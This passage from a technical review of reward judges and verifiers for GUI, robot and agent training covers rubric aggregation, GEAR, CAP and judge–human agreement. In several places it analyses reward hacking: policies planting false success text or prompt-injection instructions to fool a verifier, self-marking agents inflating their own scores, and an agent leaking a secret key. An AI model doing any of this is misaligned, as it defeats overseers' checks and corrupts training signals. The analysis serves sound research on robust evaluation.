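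The benchmark for this judge, OGRBench, contains 700 successful and 709 failed attempts on computers, phones and websites. Averaged over eight underlying models, AdaptRubric was 86.7% accurate, compared with 85.0% for ZeroGUI and 82.7% for OS-Themis. OS-Themis was stricter, so it was right 88.0% of the time when it passed an attempt, compared with 86.8% for AdaptRubric, but it missed many more of the real successes.

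Xiong and colleagues also tested each half of the criteria separately, again reporting only accuracy and F1. The counts below are calculated from those figures and are accurate to within about five attempts.

| Criteria | Accuracy | Successes passed, of 700 | Failures passed, of 709 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family rubric and specific checks | 86.9% | 598 | 83 |
| Family rubric only | 84.9% | 584 | 97 |
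| Specific checks only | 85.2% | 573 | 81 |
| Neither | 81.5% | 545 | 106 |

The specific checks account for nearly all of the reduction in false successes. Adding the family rubric lets the judge recognise about 25 more real successes without making it any stricter. Accuracy doesn't show this difference, since removing either the checks or the rubric lowers it by about two points. The note example fits this pattern less well, because the judge passed the attempt when using either one alone. With only the specific checks, it required the text to be at the top but still misread the order.

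AdaptRubric uses three model calls per attempt, compared with about 15 for OS-Themis. Its benefit in training is less certain. A phone policy trained with it succeeded on 23.93% of MobileWorld tasks, compared with 23.08% for DigiRL's judge, a difference of one task out of 117. Xiong and colleagues also built the family rubrics from attempts at MobileWorld and AndroidWorld tasks, so this result doesn't test AdaptRubric on unfamiliar material.

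### Judging the whole trace and each action

A single pass or fail doesn't show which actions caused it. The *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (Ant Group's Venus Team, September 2026) describes a policy whose developers judge both its whole trace and each action.

The trace-level judge extracts a list of key points from the instruction. For a task to post a message, these might be entering the right group, filling in the title and text, and confirming that the post went through. The judge splits the trajectory into windows, marks each click on the screenshots in red and decides which key points each window satisfies. Fixed rules handle the clear cases, and a model handles the rest. The verdict is "completed", "partial", "infeasible" or "failed", so a policy that writes the post but runs out of steps before publishing it gets "partial". The verdicts are used to sort attempts into sets for training,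 repair or review, but not directly as training labels.

Before an action runs, the action-level judge classifies it as correct, exploratory, ineffective or incorrect, using the current screenshot, the proposed action, the policy's reasoning and the goal. This can stop a bad action in time, and it covers planning and grounding in a way that a final verdict can't. However, an exploratory action is supposed to differ from an ineffective one by changing the state of the screen, which the judge can't yet observe. It has to predict the change or rely on the policy's explanation, so a confident explanation could make a useless click look like sensible exploration.

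Under a separate rule, an attempt earns partial credit only if it includes at least one valid operation specific to the task, such as selecting the requested item. Opening the app and scrolling isn't enough. This helps avoid rewarding generic activity, although a policy could still earn partial credit with one relevant action and no real prospect of finishing.

*UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* presents the two levels, along with voting among several models, as a defence against reward hacking. But its main results compare finished policies and don't isolate the effect of either level on false successes.

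Shang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents*, judge actions after the attempt instead. They divide the trajectory into subgoals, score each action and each subgoal from 0 to 1, and multiply each action's score by its subgoal's score. A perfectly executed click that serves a nearly useless subgoal might earn $1.0 \times 0.2 = 0.2$. On a benchmark of labelled actions, their judge accepted 87.8% of the good ones and rejected 73.9% of the bad ones. With one prompt template, GPT-5 accepted 92.3% of the good actions and rejected 61.6% of the bad ones. With a stricter template, it rejected 86.0% of the bad actions but accepted only 64.8% of the good ones.

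### Checking the system state directly

When a task has a definite end state, a program can read that state without interpreting screenshots. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from XLANG Lab and its collaborators, applies this approach to much longer tasks than those in OSWorld-Verified. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. In one task, the policy must file an expense claim by combining receipts, bank records and an earlier report, and deal with a new email that arrives partway through.

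The benchmark scores the final state of each task against an average of 27.25 checkpoints, which can be met in any order, so the policy can choose its own route. Most checkpoints are programs that inspect files, settings or records. When a program can't judge something, such as whether an edited image looks right, a model answers a list of yes-or-no questions. Model-based judging contributes 11.53% of the total score and never more than half of the score for any one task. The developers accept a judging prompt only if it is consistently accurate on both correct results and incorrect ones that closely resemble them.

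Even rare errors would add up quickly if a model judged every checkpoint. A judge that was right on 95% of checkpoints, with independent errors, would make at least one mistake on about three quarters of tasks with 27 checkpoints.

The checkpoints also distinguish partial progress from completion. In the benchmark's June 2026 tests, Claude Opus 4.8 earned 54.8% of the available credit but completed only 20.6% of the tasks. Partial credit could help training when every attempt fails, but it could also teach a policy to earn credit for easy checkpoints and skip the last essential step.

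Agents can exploit direct checks too. If the task is to find the shortest walking route and the program checks only the waypoints, a driving route can earn credit. OSWorld 2.0 looked for such gaps through manual review, adversarial tests written by coding agents and trial runs with strong models. It also checked for the opposite error, in which a correct solution loses credit because of harmless formatting differences. Separate safety checks cover damage outside the task. In one run, a policy pushed a project to GitLab as asked but published a secret key with it.

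This much preparation is practical for 108 tasks, but it would take a lot of work for the 6,000 that Cui and colleagues used in training. An acting verifier could help most with those training tasks, where few people will be checking its work.

### The risks of a verifier that acts

A verifier that acts can change the state it is meant to check. To see whether Do Not Disturb is on, it might click the switch and turn it on, then pass a failed attempt. It might also save an unsaved file while inspecting it. In the published example, the verifier opened the wrong menu, which contained the power controls. It recovered by pressing Escape, but another wrong click could have changed a setting or shut the computer down.

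Cui and colleagues enforce their read-only mode with a prompt instruction and a second model that checks for forbidden operations, but neither makes changes impossible. The small difference in accuracy between restricted and unrestricted verification suggests that harmful changes were rare on these tasks, but it doesn't show how many there were. The researchers recommend isolated environments with limited permissions. Checking a copy of the computer would protect the original state, but they found that saving and restoring whole virtual machines took too much time and storage.

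The verifier also reads text that the policy wrote. VAGEN's summary removes the policy's plans but keeps its descriptions of the screen, and the model that writes the summary sees only the policy's text, not the screenshots. A false report that a switch is on can therefore reach the verifier as an observation. If that report seems conclusive, the verifier can stop at the first stage without using its tools.

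Files and web pages could also mislead the verifier. A policy could write in a desktop document that every requirement has been met, or leave a terminal window open with output that looks like a successful test. GRPO would reinforce such text if it helped attempts pass, with or without any intent to deceive. The text could also contain instructions to the verifier, which is called prompt injection. Computer-use agents are known to be vulnerable to such instructions and to harmful requests. On OSHarm, a safety test covering prompt injection, deliberate misuse and damaging mistakes, the models compared in *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* carried out the harmful behaviour in 11% to 39% of tasks.

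VAGEN's training run raised the policy's success rate on independent scripts. The policy may also have learned to get failed tasks past the verifier, but if so, that didn't cancel the gain. Cui and colleagues don't compare the verifier's pass rate with the scripts' over the course of training, which would show whether this happened.

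## Combining criteria that depend on one another: GEAR and trees of criteria

Some criteria are meaningful only if others are met. For the cup task, a judge might check whether the arm picks up the red cup and whether it sets the cup down neatly on the shelf. If the arm neatly shelves a blue cup, it meets the second criterion but shouldn't get credit for it. A weighted sum gives that credit anyway. With equal weights, the video scores 0.5, the same as a video in which the arm picks up the red cup and then drops it.

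The October robot judge's failure gate handles one such dependence by cancelling the credit for clean footage when the task fails. Rubrics for written answers can contain many more. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) presents GEAR, a method that records which criteria depend on which and discounts the unearned credit.

### How GEAR links the criteria

Before training, a language model is given each question and its rubric and builds a graph that links each condition to the criteria that depend on it. The model isn't given any answers, so every attempt at a question is scored with the same graph. Each type of link has a retention factor $\lambda$, the share of the dependent criterion's score that is kept if the condition fails. The examples below come from the model's instructions for medical questions.

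| Type of link | $\lambda$ | Condition | Dependent criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak prerequisite | 0.6 | Suggests a muscle strain | Adds that warm compresses may help |
| Strong prerequisite | 0.2 | Explains that a potassium level is normal | Concludes that low potassium is unlikely to be the main cause |
| Activation | 0 | Mentions that the patient is pregnant | Recommends a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy (a penalty) |

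During training, a judge gives each criterion $i$ a score $p_i$ from 0 to 1, which GEAR treats as the probability that the criterion holds. If GEAR knew for certain which conditions held, it would adjust that probability to

$$\alpha_i = p_i \prod_{j} \lambda_{ji}^{\,1-C_j}$$

where $j$ runs over the conditions of criterion $i$, and $C_j$ is 1 if condition $j$ holds and 0 if it doesn't. Since GEAR has only probabilities for the conditions too, it works through the graph from the first criteria to the last and calculates

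$$\hat q_i = p_i \prod_{j} \left(\hat q_j + (1-\hat q_j)\lambda_{ji}\right)$$

A criterion without conditions keeps its original score. The reward is then a weighted sum of the adjusted probabilities, in which penalties have negative weights:

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i \hat q_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

If "picks up the red cup" is a strong prerequisite for "sets the cup down neatly", the video with the blue cup now gets 0.1 instead of 0.5, while the video with the dropped red cup still gets 0.5. Setting every $\lambda$ to 1 makes GEAR a flat weighted sum, and setting every $\lambda$ to 0 makes it a hard gate if the conditions are yes-or-no. The calculation is exact when each criterion has at most one condition. When a criterion has several, GEAR treats them as independent, which made little difference on the graphs that Lv and colleagues used.

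In the pregnancy example, GEAR can cancel a penalty that should apply. If an answer recommends the unsafe drug without mentioning the pregnancy, the condition fails and GEAR cancels the penalty. An answer that mentions the pregnancy and recommends the same drug receives the full penalty. A policy could therefore raise its reward by ignoring the pregnancy. The condition should be whether the patient is pregnant, which is clear from the question, not whether the answer mentions it. Lv and colleagues don't report how many links in their graphs have this form.

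### One chain under four rules

Suppose grounding depends on the plan, the outcome depends on grounding, and a judge gives the plan 0.2 and the other two 0.9 each. The mean of the scores is 0.67 and their product is 0.16. A gate that requires a planning score of at least 0.5 gives 0. With strong prerequisites, GEAR reduces grounding to $0.9 \times (0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.2) = 0.32$ and the outcome to 0.41, which lowers the mean to 0.31.

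The next table changes only the planning score. When the gate is open, it pays the mean.

| Rule | Plan 0.2 | Plan 0.49 | Plan 0.51 | Plan 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Gate at 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Product | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.73 |
| GEAR, strong links | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.83 |

The mean assumes that grounding and outcome are worth the same however good the plan was. The gate assumes that a suitable plan is essential and that the judge can reliably tell whether the plan scores above or below 0.5. The product assumes that the scores are real probabilities, each estimated assuming the earlier criteria hold. It also shrinks as the chain gets longer, so five scores of 0.9 give only 0.59. GEAR assumes that someone has drawn the right links between criteria and chosen sensible retention factors.

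If the judge gives 0.2 to a plan that deserved 0.9, the attempt loses about a quarter of its reward under the mean, 63% under GEAR, 78% under the product and all of it under the gate. If the judge instead gives 0.9 to a plan that deserved 0.2, an attempt that should have earned nothing under the gate gets a reward of 0.90, while under the mean the reward is only 0.23 too high. A stricter rule therefore increases the reward a policy can gain by fooling the judge about the first criterion.

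None of these rules lets a later score correct an earlier one. On a real robot, a cup can hardly reach the shelf without a workable plan, so an outcome score of 0.9 is a good reason to doubt a planning score of 0.2. GEAR's links only let a failed condition lower the scores that depend on it. This limitation matters less in generated video, where a good outcome doesn't require a workable plan.

### GEAR against flat sums and hard gates

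Lv and colleagues trained two policies, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with each of three rules. Qwen3-8B scored the criteria under all three rules, and the hard gate used the same graph as GEAR. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, graded the final answers. The benchmarks cover medical advice, writing and legal analysis.

| Rule | HealthBench | WritingBench | PLawBench | Average | Average, Llama policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
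| Flat weighted sum | 56.7 | 74.1 | 68.4 | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gate | 54.6 | 72.5 | 65.0 | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| GEAR | 62.9 | 79.6 | 75.2 | 72.6 | 73.9 |

The results are averaged over three runs, with standard deviations below one point, so GEAR's lead of six to seven points over the flat sum isn't run-to-run noise. GEAR also led with a different judge, GPT-4.1, under HealthBench's official set-up, where it averaged 61.5 over the two policies and the flat sum averaged 55.2. In a blind comparison of 250 pairs of answers, people preferred GEAR's in 72.9% of the pairs that weren't ties, but they judged how well the answers seemed to fit the rubric, not whether the medical or legal content was correct.

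The HealthBench result is a little surprising, because the flat policy trained on the same rule that HealthBench uses for its official score, a weighted sum, and still lost by six points. This may be because Qwen3-8B often mistakenly gives credit to criteria whose conditions have failed, and GEAR discounts that credit.

Some of GEAR's gain doesn't require its equations. When Lv and colleagues wrote each condition into the text of the dependent criterion and used a flat sum, the Qwen policy's average rose from 66.4 to 69.9, more than half of GEAR's full improvement. Random links lowered the average to 65.6, so the links have to be meaningful. Giving every real link the same retention factor produced an average of 70.0.

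The hard gate was at a disadvantage because it treated even weak prerequisites as all-or-nothing. Lv and colleagues define a weak prerequisite as one whose dependent criterion can earn some credit on its own. In another run, they cut the retention factors to 0.13 for weak links and almost zero for strong ones. These settings are nearly as strict as the gate, but the policy averaged 68.0, four points higher than with the gate. The gate's main problem is probably that it turns uncertain scores into yes-or-no decisions.

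Lv and colleagues also measured the unearned credit directly and report that GEAR removed 96.5% of it. This is hard to reconcile with the formula, which always leaves at least 60% of the credit after a single failed weak prerequisite and 20% after a strong one. That figure would require nearly all the unearned credit to have been on activation links or on criteria with several failed conditions, but 70% of the dependent criteria have only one condition. On 300 cases that people labelled, GEAR removed 88% of the unearned credit and kept 65% of the properly earned credit, while the hard gate kept only 23% of the properly earned credit.

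All of this depends on the graph being accurate. Two annotators checked 180 links and found 91.7% of them valid. Of the valid links, 87.3% had the right type, so about four in five of the links checked were fully correct. Nobody checked how many links the model had missed.

### When stricter rules help

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) reports a case in which a stricter rule worked better than a weighted sum. Its ProRubric method sorts the criteria for a question into two to five groups, such as the phases of a medical consultation. A group earns credit only if the answer meets all its criteria and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. When the prompt was only "My baby has a fever", a policy trained on a weighted sum wrote 10,900 characters and met neither of the two criteria that doctors had written for the case, while the ProRubric policy wrote 5,300 and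 met both.

This is consistent with the poor result for Lv and colleagues' hard gate. ProRubric's judge gives one verdict for a whole group, so a mistake about one criterion doesn't affect a chain of others. Credit also adds up across groups, so failing one group doesn't remove the credit for the rest.

GEAR's HealthBench result is based on the benchmark's own criteria, so it doesn't show whether GEAR would keep a policy from getting worse at key decisions. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the weighted sum raised a small Qwen policy's score on those criteria from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria about whether the answer got the key decision right fell from 54.1 to 26.0. ProRubric recovered only part of that loss, reaching 36.8.

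In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gate the whole reward. They label each criterion essential or additional, and an answer gets zero if it fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. Before applying the gate, they rescale each criterion's scores within the group of attempts. If every attempt passes a criterion, the lowest score becomes 0.5 and the highest becomes 1. An answer that scores 0.95 on two essential criteria can therefore drop to 0.5 on both and get zero because other attempts scored 0.99. Rescaling widens the score differences that GRPO learns from, but the gate then no longer measures whether an answer is good enough.

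### CAP's tree of browser checks

A tree is simpler than GEAR's graph, since each check belongs to only one broader question. *CAP* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, August 2026), a benchmark for agents that use web browsers, uses trees to score 420 tasks that run across several websites. In one task, the agent gathers material for a film script about AI ethics. It has to choose five science-fiction films on IMDb, look up their reviews on Letterboxd, find related novels on Goodreads and academic papers on Semantic Scholar, and pick YouTube videos about two of the films.

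For each task, a language model writes a script that builds the tree. The lowest checks get 0 or 1 from a judge that reads the agent's answer and opens the web pages it cites. The script marks each check as critical or non-critical, and the score of a broader question $v$ is

$$s(v) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if any critical check below it scores less than 1} \\ \text{mean of the non-critical checks} & \text{if all critical checks pass and there are non-critical ones} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

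In the film task, the Semantic Scholar step has two critical checks. The agent must have sorted the papers by citations, and each of the five papers must have at least 100 citations. If one has 90, the step scores zero.

Under this formula, a failed non-critical check can reduce a step's score to 0 even when the agent passes every critical check. A step with two critical checks and no others scores 1 if the agent passes both. If the step also has one non-critical check and the agent fails it, the mean of the non-critical checks is 0, so the step scores 0, the same as if the agent had done nothing. Counting the passed critical checks in the mean would avoid this.

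An agent can also earn undeserved credit for whole steps. The instructions for writing the scripts recommend making the top-level steps non-critical so that agents can earn partial credit. An agent that chose five unsuitable films would score zero on the IMDb step but could still earn credit for well-sourced reviews and videos of those films, unless a later check referred back to the original requirements. GEAR could discount the later steps with a link from the first.

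Xu and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with a person's on 100 answers. The verdicts matched on 96, with a kappa of 0.84. On the other four, the judge passed an answer that the person failed. The judge passed only 17 answers in total, so almost a quarter of its passes were wrong. The comparison covered only complete success or failure, not the tree's partial scores, which varied with the judge. The browser agent Comet scored 48.0% with GPT-4o as the judge and 39.3% with GLM, although the three systems compared ranked in the same order with all five judges tested. Xu and colleagues used the tree only for evaluation, not to train a policy.

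### Rubrics that a parent agent writes

Some agents split a task into subtasks of their own invention, for which nobody has written a rubric. In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) train such a policy, in work published in October. A parent agent hands subtasks to sub-agents, which are copies of the same policy and can delegate further, up to three levels deep. Before a sub-agent starts, its parent writes a short list of success criteria with weights that add up to 1. The list is then fixed, so the parent can't adapt it to what the sub-agent does. Once the sub-agent has finished, a separate call to the same policy scores the work:

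$$s = g \sum_j w_j c_j$$

Here $c_j$ is the score for criterion $j$, $w_j$ is its weight, and $g$ is a gate that is 0 if the sub-agent didn't complete the subtask. The formula gives the sub-agent's reward. The top-level agent is rewarded for the result of the whole task, which a program checks, so generous scores for sub-agents don't add to its reward.

A separate reward covers planning. If the whole task succeeds, each decision to delegate earns credit in proportion to the share of the smallest subtasks it led to. Lyu and colleagues count these subtasks equally and name this as a limitation. A policy could earn more by splitting delegated work into many trivial pieces.

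The policy being trained therefore writes the rubric, does the work and marks it. Lyu and colleagues recognise the risk that it could learn to produce high scores instead of good work. Updates that train the policy to do subtasks don't directly train it to write or apply rubrics. They train rubric writing separately, by having the policy attempt the same subtask eight times and comparing the rubric's scores with verdicts from outside. The loss is

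$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{(a,b)\in\mathcal{P}} \max(0,\ \delta - s_a + s_b)$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ contains every pair in which attempt $a$ did better than attempt $b$ according to the outside verdict. The loss is zero when the rubric puts the better attempt ahead by at least the margin $\delta$ in every pair.

On TextCraft-Synth, a crafting game, a program gives the outside verdicts. On TextWorld-Sync, a set of cooking tasks with shared ingredients and tools, another language model gives them, so the protection there is only as good as that model's judgement.

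The loss also measures only the order of the scores, so it would stay the same if the policy marked every attempt 0.3 higher. GRPO would cancel the increase by subtracting the average for attempts at the same task, but Lyu and colleagues subtract the average result of other attempts at the whole task. If those attempts all failed, the average is zero, and training reinforces any sub-agent with a positive score. Generous marking would do the most harm on hard tasks, where it would reinforce mediocre work on a subtask along with good work.

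Training the rubric writer helped. The table shows the share of whole tasks that succeeded. The first two rows give results without the planning reward.

| Training | TextCraft-Synth | TextWorld-Sync |
|---|---|---|
| Own rubrics, rubric writing not trained | 72.3% | 51.1% |
| Own rubrics, rubric writing trained | 74.8% | 60.3% |
| The same with the planning reward | 74.3% | 65.1% |
| Pass-or-fail verdicts from outside | 68.9% | 51.9% |

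On TextCraft-Synth, the policy succeeded on 73.1% of tasks when Kimi, a much larger model, wrote and applied the rubrics. It succeeded on 74.8% with the trained rubric writer. The difference is within the normal variation between runs, so self-marking did about as well as marking by a stronger model.

A program measured these success rates, so any gaming of the rubrics didn't outweigh the benefits of training. Lyu and colleagues also tried rewarding rubrics for spreading their scores widely, and success fell to 65.8%. This shows that a badly chosen goal for the rubric writer does harm, but it doesn't test whether the policy learns to exploit its own marking. They say self-evaluation could be gamed, and they leave open how robust it is when verification is less reliable. Comparing the policy's marks with outside verdicts throughout training would test for such gaming, and it would take little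 extra work on TextCraft-Synth because the program can already check every subtask.

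## Does scoring in parts match people better? The comparative experiments

The designers of all these systems expect a judge that scores several parts to agree with people better than one that gives a single overall mark. A fair test would use the same judge, items and human labels, and change only the form of scoring. The judge would give each item an overall mark in one run and mark each part separately in the other, using a rule chosen in advance to combine the part marks.

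A fair comparison also needs people to label the items with an overall verdict, because labels made by filling in the judge's own checklist give the checklist judge an unfair advantage. A judge that marks four parts in separate calls does four times the work of one that gives a single overall mark, so it should be compared with the average of four overall marks.

None of the teams discussed so far ran this test in full. Xiong and colleagues came closest by having the same models judge the same attempts with and without written criteria. The criteria raised accuracy, but the models returned a single pass or fail in both cases. The gain therefore came from telling them what to look for, and separate scores might not have added anything. Li and colleagues' task decomposition helped one underlying model but not the other.

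### When parts should reduce error

Averaging several marks cancels some of a judge's random errors. Suppose $k$ component scores have errors with the same variance $\sigma^2$, and any two of those errors have correlation $r$. The error variance of their mean is

$$\frac{1}{k^2}\left(k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)r\sigma^2\right) = \sigma^2\,\frac{1+(k-1)r}{k}$$

The term $k\sigma^2$ is the sum of the separate variances, and the other term is the sum of the covariances of all pairs. The table shows the fraction of the original variance that remains.

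| Correlation of errors | 2 parts | 4 parts | 10 parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.91 |

As the number of parts grows, the fraction approaches $r$, so a longer checklist can't remove errors that the parts share. Shared errors are likely when one model scores every part from the same frames. If it mistakes the blue cup for the red one, its grounding and outcome scores will both be too high.

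A part can also be harder to mark than the whole. If the errors on four parts have a correlation of 0.6, the advantage disappears once each part's error variance is 43% larger than that of a single overall mark. If the errors are independent, the variance would have to be four times as large. The formula covers only random error. If the judge marks every part half a point too high, the mean will also be half a point too high.

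Measuring $r$ requires subtracting a human score from the judge's score for each part of each item, then correlating these differences across parts. Correlating the judge's scores directly gives the wrong answer, because a good video is often good in several ways.

### Two scores with human labels

*RoboJudge* has the labels needed to measure this correlation but doesn't report it. Each of its 800 videos has two human ratings from 1 to 5, one for physical adherence and one for instruction alignment. Physical adherence covers whether the robot or hand keeps its shape, objects persist and contact looks real. Annotators rated it without seeing the instruction. Instruction alignment covers whether the right agent handles the right object and reaches the goal, so it combines grounding and outcome.

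One person labelled each video, another reviewed the labels and an expert decided the final labels. By the last of four practice rounds, pairs of annotators gave the same rating 52.9% of the time and ratings within one point of each other 92.1% of the time.

The table shows how closely some of the judges matched the final labels. Correlation measures whether the judge's ratings rise and fall with the human ones, and squared error also penalises a judge that is too generous or too harsh. The last row is calculated from RoboJudge's figures for random guessing.

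| Judge | Physics, correlation | Instruction, correlation | Physics, squared error | Instruction, squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 0.61 | 0.71 | 1.95 | 0.92 |
| Seed-2.1-Lite | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 1.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 1.28 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 1.36 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.38 | 0.46 | 3.01 | 2.31 |
| RoboJudge-9B | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
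| Always answering 3 | none | none | 1.35 | 1.63 |

Most judges agreed with people less on physics than on instructions, as did the June robot judge, whose overall agreement was 91%. Some of their mistakes were large. GPT-5.5 missed extra hands in one video, and Qwen3-VL-32B reported a successful placement when the bottle had landed beside its target.

Gemini-3.7-Flash had the highest physics correlation of the 29 existing judges, but its squared error was higher than if it had always answered 3. It was too harsh, rating 65.5% of the videos lower than people did. Rescaling its ratings with the best-fitting straight line would cut the squared error from 1.95 to about 0.84, close to RoboJudge-9B's.

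The effect of this harshness depends on the aggregation rule. If a judge takes one point off every attempt's physics score, a weighted sum falls by the same amount for every attempt, and GRPO cancels the change. A gate with a fixed threshold would reject more attempts, and a rule that multiplies by the physics score would change the gaps between the attempts' total scores.

RoboJudge-9B is Qwen3.5-9B trained further on 12,351 videos with human-checked scores. Training raised its correlation over both ratings combined from 0.40 to 0.72. The form of scoring stayed the same, so good labels alone can make a large difference. On physics, though, its lead over Gemini-3.7-Flash was only 0.034, with a 95% interval from −0.011 to 0.078. It matched the final human rating exactly on 43% of videos for physics and 51% for instructions. That isn't far below the 52.9% agreement between pairs of annotators,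 although that figure comes from a different set of videos.

The researchers then used RoboJudge-9B to score 17 video generators on 50 prompts. LingBot Video MoE Base had the highest physics score, 3.96, but scored only 2.64 for following instructions. SVD-XT had a similar gap, with 3.36 for physics and 1.94 for instructions. Cosmos3-Nano scored 3.35 and 3.50, so its average of 3.43 is close to LingBot's 3.30. The averages don't show that LingBot's videos are believable but follow instructions much less well. These scores come from the trained judge, but the human labels contain similar cases. People gave one video of a gripper 4 for physics but 2 for instructions, because the gripper didn't finish packing.

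The two scores have a correlation of 0.59 across the 17 generators. Part of this correlation arises because better generators tend to do better on both scores, and part may come from errors that the scores share. If the errors themselves had a correlation of 0.59, averaging the two scores would reduce the error variance by only a fifth.

The two scores carry more information than one. But RoboJudge has no overall human rating and no judge that gives a single score, so it can't show whether combining the two scores makes a judge agree more closely with people's overall ratings.

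### Rating one attempt or choosing between two

Judges can rate attempts one at a time or choose the better of two, and which method they use can affect their agreement with people as much as the number of parts does. In *TrustRoboReward*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on robot videos and on answers to questions about them. On 1,000 items that people had also judged, their 4-billion-parameter model had a Spearman correlation with people's judgments of 0.42 when it gave ratings and 0.55 when it chose between two items. RoboReward-4B, an earlier robot reward model, had correlations of 0.38 and 0.49. Every other model they compared also did better when choosing.

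A judge that gives accurate ratings can still be poor at comparisons. The larger RoboReward model, with 8 billion parameters, was the most accurate model in Wang and colleagues' main comparison at rating a robot's progress on a scale of 1 to 5, with an average error of 0.88 points. But when it had to say which of two videos was better, or call a tie, it agreed with people only 61% of the time. Their own 4-billion-parameter model had a slightly larger rating error, 0.96, but agreed with people on 83% of the comparisons. RoboReward had learned only to give ratings, so its unfamiliarity with comparisons may explain some of the gap.

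GPT-5-mini supplied both the ratings and the direct choices used as training labels, and in 20.15% of pairs its ratings put the two items in the opposite order from its choice. Wang and colleagues trusted the choices and changed the ratings as little as possible to fit them. Suppose four videos, from worst to best according to the choices, have ratings of 1, 3, 2 and 5. The middle two ratings are in the wrong order, so both become their average, 2.5, which rounds to 3. The final ratings are 1, 3, 3 and 5.

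Using the choices to correct the ratings provably brings the ratings (before rounding) closer to the truth if the choices are right. But GPT-5-mini's choices matched the human labels only 82% of the time on the test set, so the corrections probably spread some mistakes too. With the full method, which includes extra reinforcement learning on the corrected ratings, the share of test pairs on which the judge's ratings and choices agreed rose from 65% to 72%, but its overall score against the human labels rose only from 77.1 to 78.0.

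In a comparison of whole and part scoring, both judges must answer the same kind of question. Otherwise, a judge that chooses between whole videos could beat one that rates their parts simply because choosing is easier. Choosing also takes more judgements in training, since comparing every pair of 16 attempts takes 120 judgements, while rating each attempt takes only 16.

### Judging long agent trajectories

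Robot videos are short, whereas an agent's trajectory can contain dozens of messages and tool results. In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang and colleagues built Plan-RewardBench, a benchmark of paired trajectories. It has 484 pairs on complex planning, 361 on recovering from errors, 275 in which the available tools are irrelevant or missing, and 51 on refusing unsafe requests. They tested three kinds of evaluator. Scalar reward models score each trajectory separately, while general language models and specialised generative reward models read both and choose one.

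The table gives pairwise accuracy in percent for one or more of each kind. The average also includes three easier or single-turn planning sets.

| Evaluator | Type | Hard multi-turn planning | Error recovery | Safety refusal | Irrelevant tools | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | General | 68.8 | 73.8 | 55.9 | 63.7 | 70.0 |
| Inf-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Scalar | 65.0 | 69.8 | 58.5 | 66.9 | 69.2 |
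| Gemini-3-Flash | General | 47.5 | 67.3 | 78.4 | 75.6 | 69.1 |
| GPT-5 | General | 45.8 | 69.4 | 84.8 | 69.7 | 68.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B) | Scalar | 61.4 | 75.4 | 56.9 | 65.5 | 66.5 |
| RRM-32B | Generative | 62.1 | 67.2 | 60.3 | 61.2 | 66.5 |

The averages are close, but the judges have very different strengths. GPT-5 is the best at recognising a proper refusal but does no better than guessing on hard multi-turn planning. Qwen-Plus shows nearly the opposite pattern. Some of this may be noise, since those two sets contain only 51 and 73 pairs, but the gaps are large.

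This suggests using different judges for different parts. Using the most accurate evaluator for each of the seven sets would give an average of 77.0%, seven points above Qwen-Plus. That figure is too optimistic because it comes from choosing the judges on the same pairs used to measure their accuracy. Still, the potential gain is larger than the differences between the best scalar, generative and general evaluators.

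Accuracy also fell as inputs got longer. It was fairly stable below 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and dropped sharply above 32,000, where several evaluators did worse than guessing. Judges that read both trajectories together declined most steeply, probably because they had twice as much text to read. Most pairs are much shorter than 32,000 tokens, so the results above that length probably rest on few examples. Even so, the advantage of choosing between two trajectories over rating each one separately may shrink or disappear for long tasks.

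A separate check might catch some of these mistakes. When a user changed the request partway through, weak judges often preferred the agent that had carried out the original plan. Judges also rewarded agents for repeating a failed call unchanged and for calling tools when a direct answer would have been enough. A policy could exploit the latter by adding pointless tool calls. A component that checked only whether the trajectory met the latest request might help with the first mistake, but every evaluator in the benchmark judged the trajectory as a whole.

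The labels also limit what the benchmark can show about human agreement. Three language models scored each trajectory, a further model check confirmed the direction of each pair, and people audited 291 pairs. The audit's kappas measure how well two people agreed with each other, not with the models' labels.

### Right verdicts for reasons people reject

A judge can choose the answer that people prefer without noticing why they prefer it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured how often this happens. They took answer pairs from HelpSteer3, a collection in which experts had explained their preferences, and had GPT-5 split each explanation into separate reasons. Each judge then gave five reasons and a verdict, and another model matched the judge's reasons with the human ones. Each reason could be matched only once, so a vague remark couldn't count several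 times. Their measure, rationale consistency, is

$$RC = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{S_n}{H_n}$$

where $N$ is the number of answer pairs, $H_n$ is the number of human reasons for pair $n$, and $S_n$ is the total score of the best set of matches.

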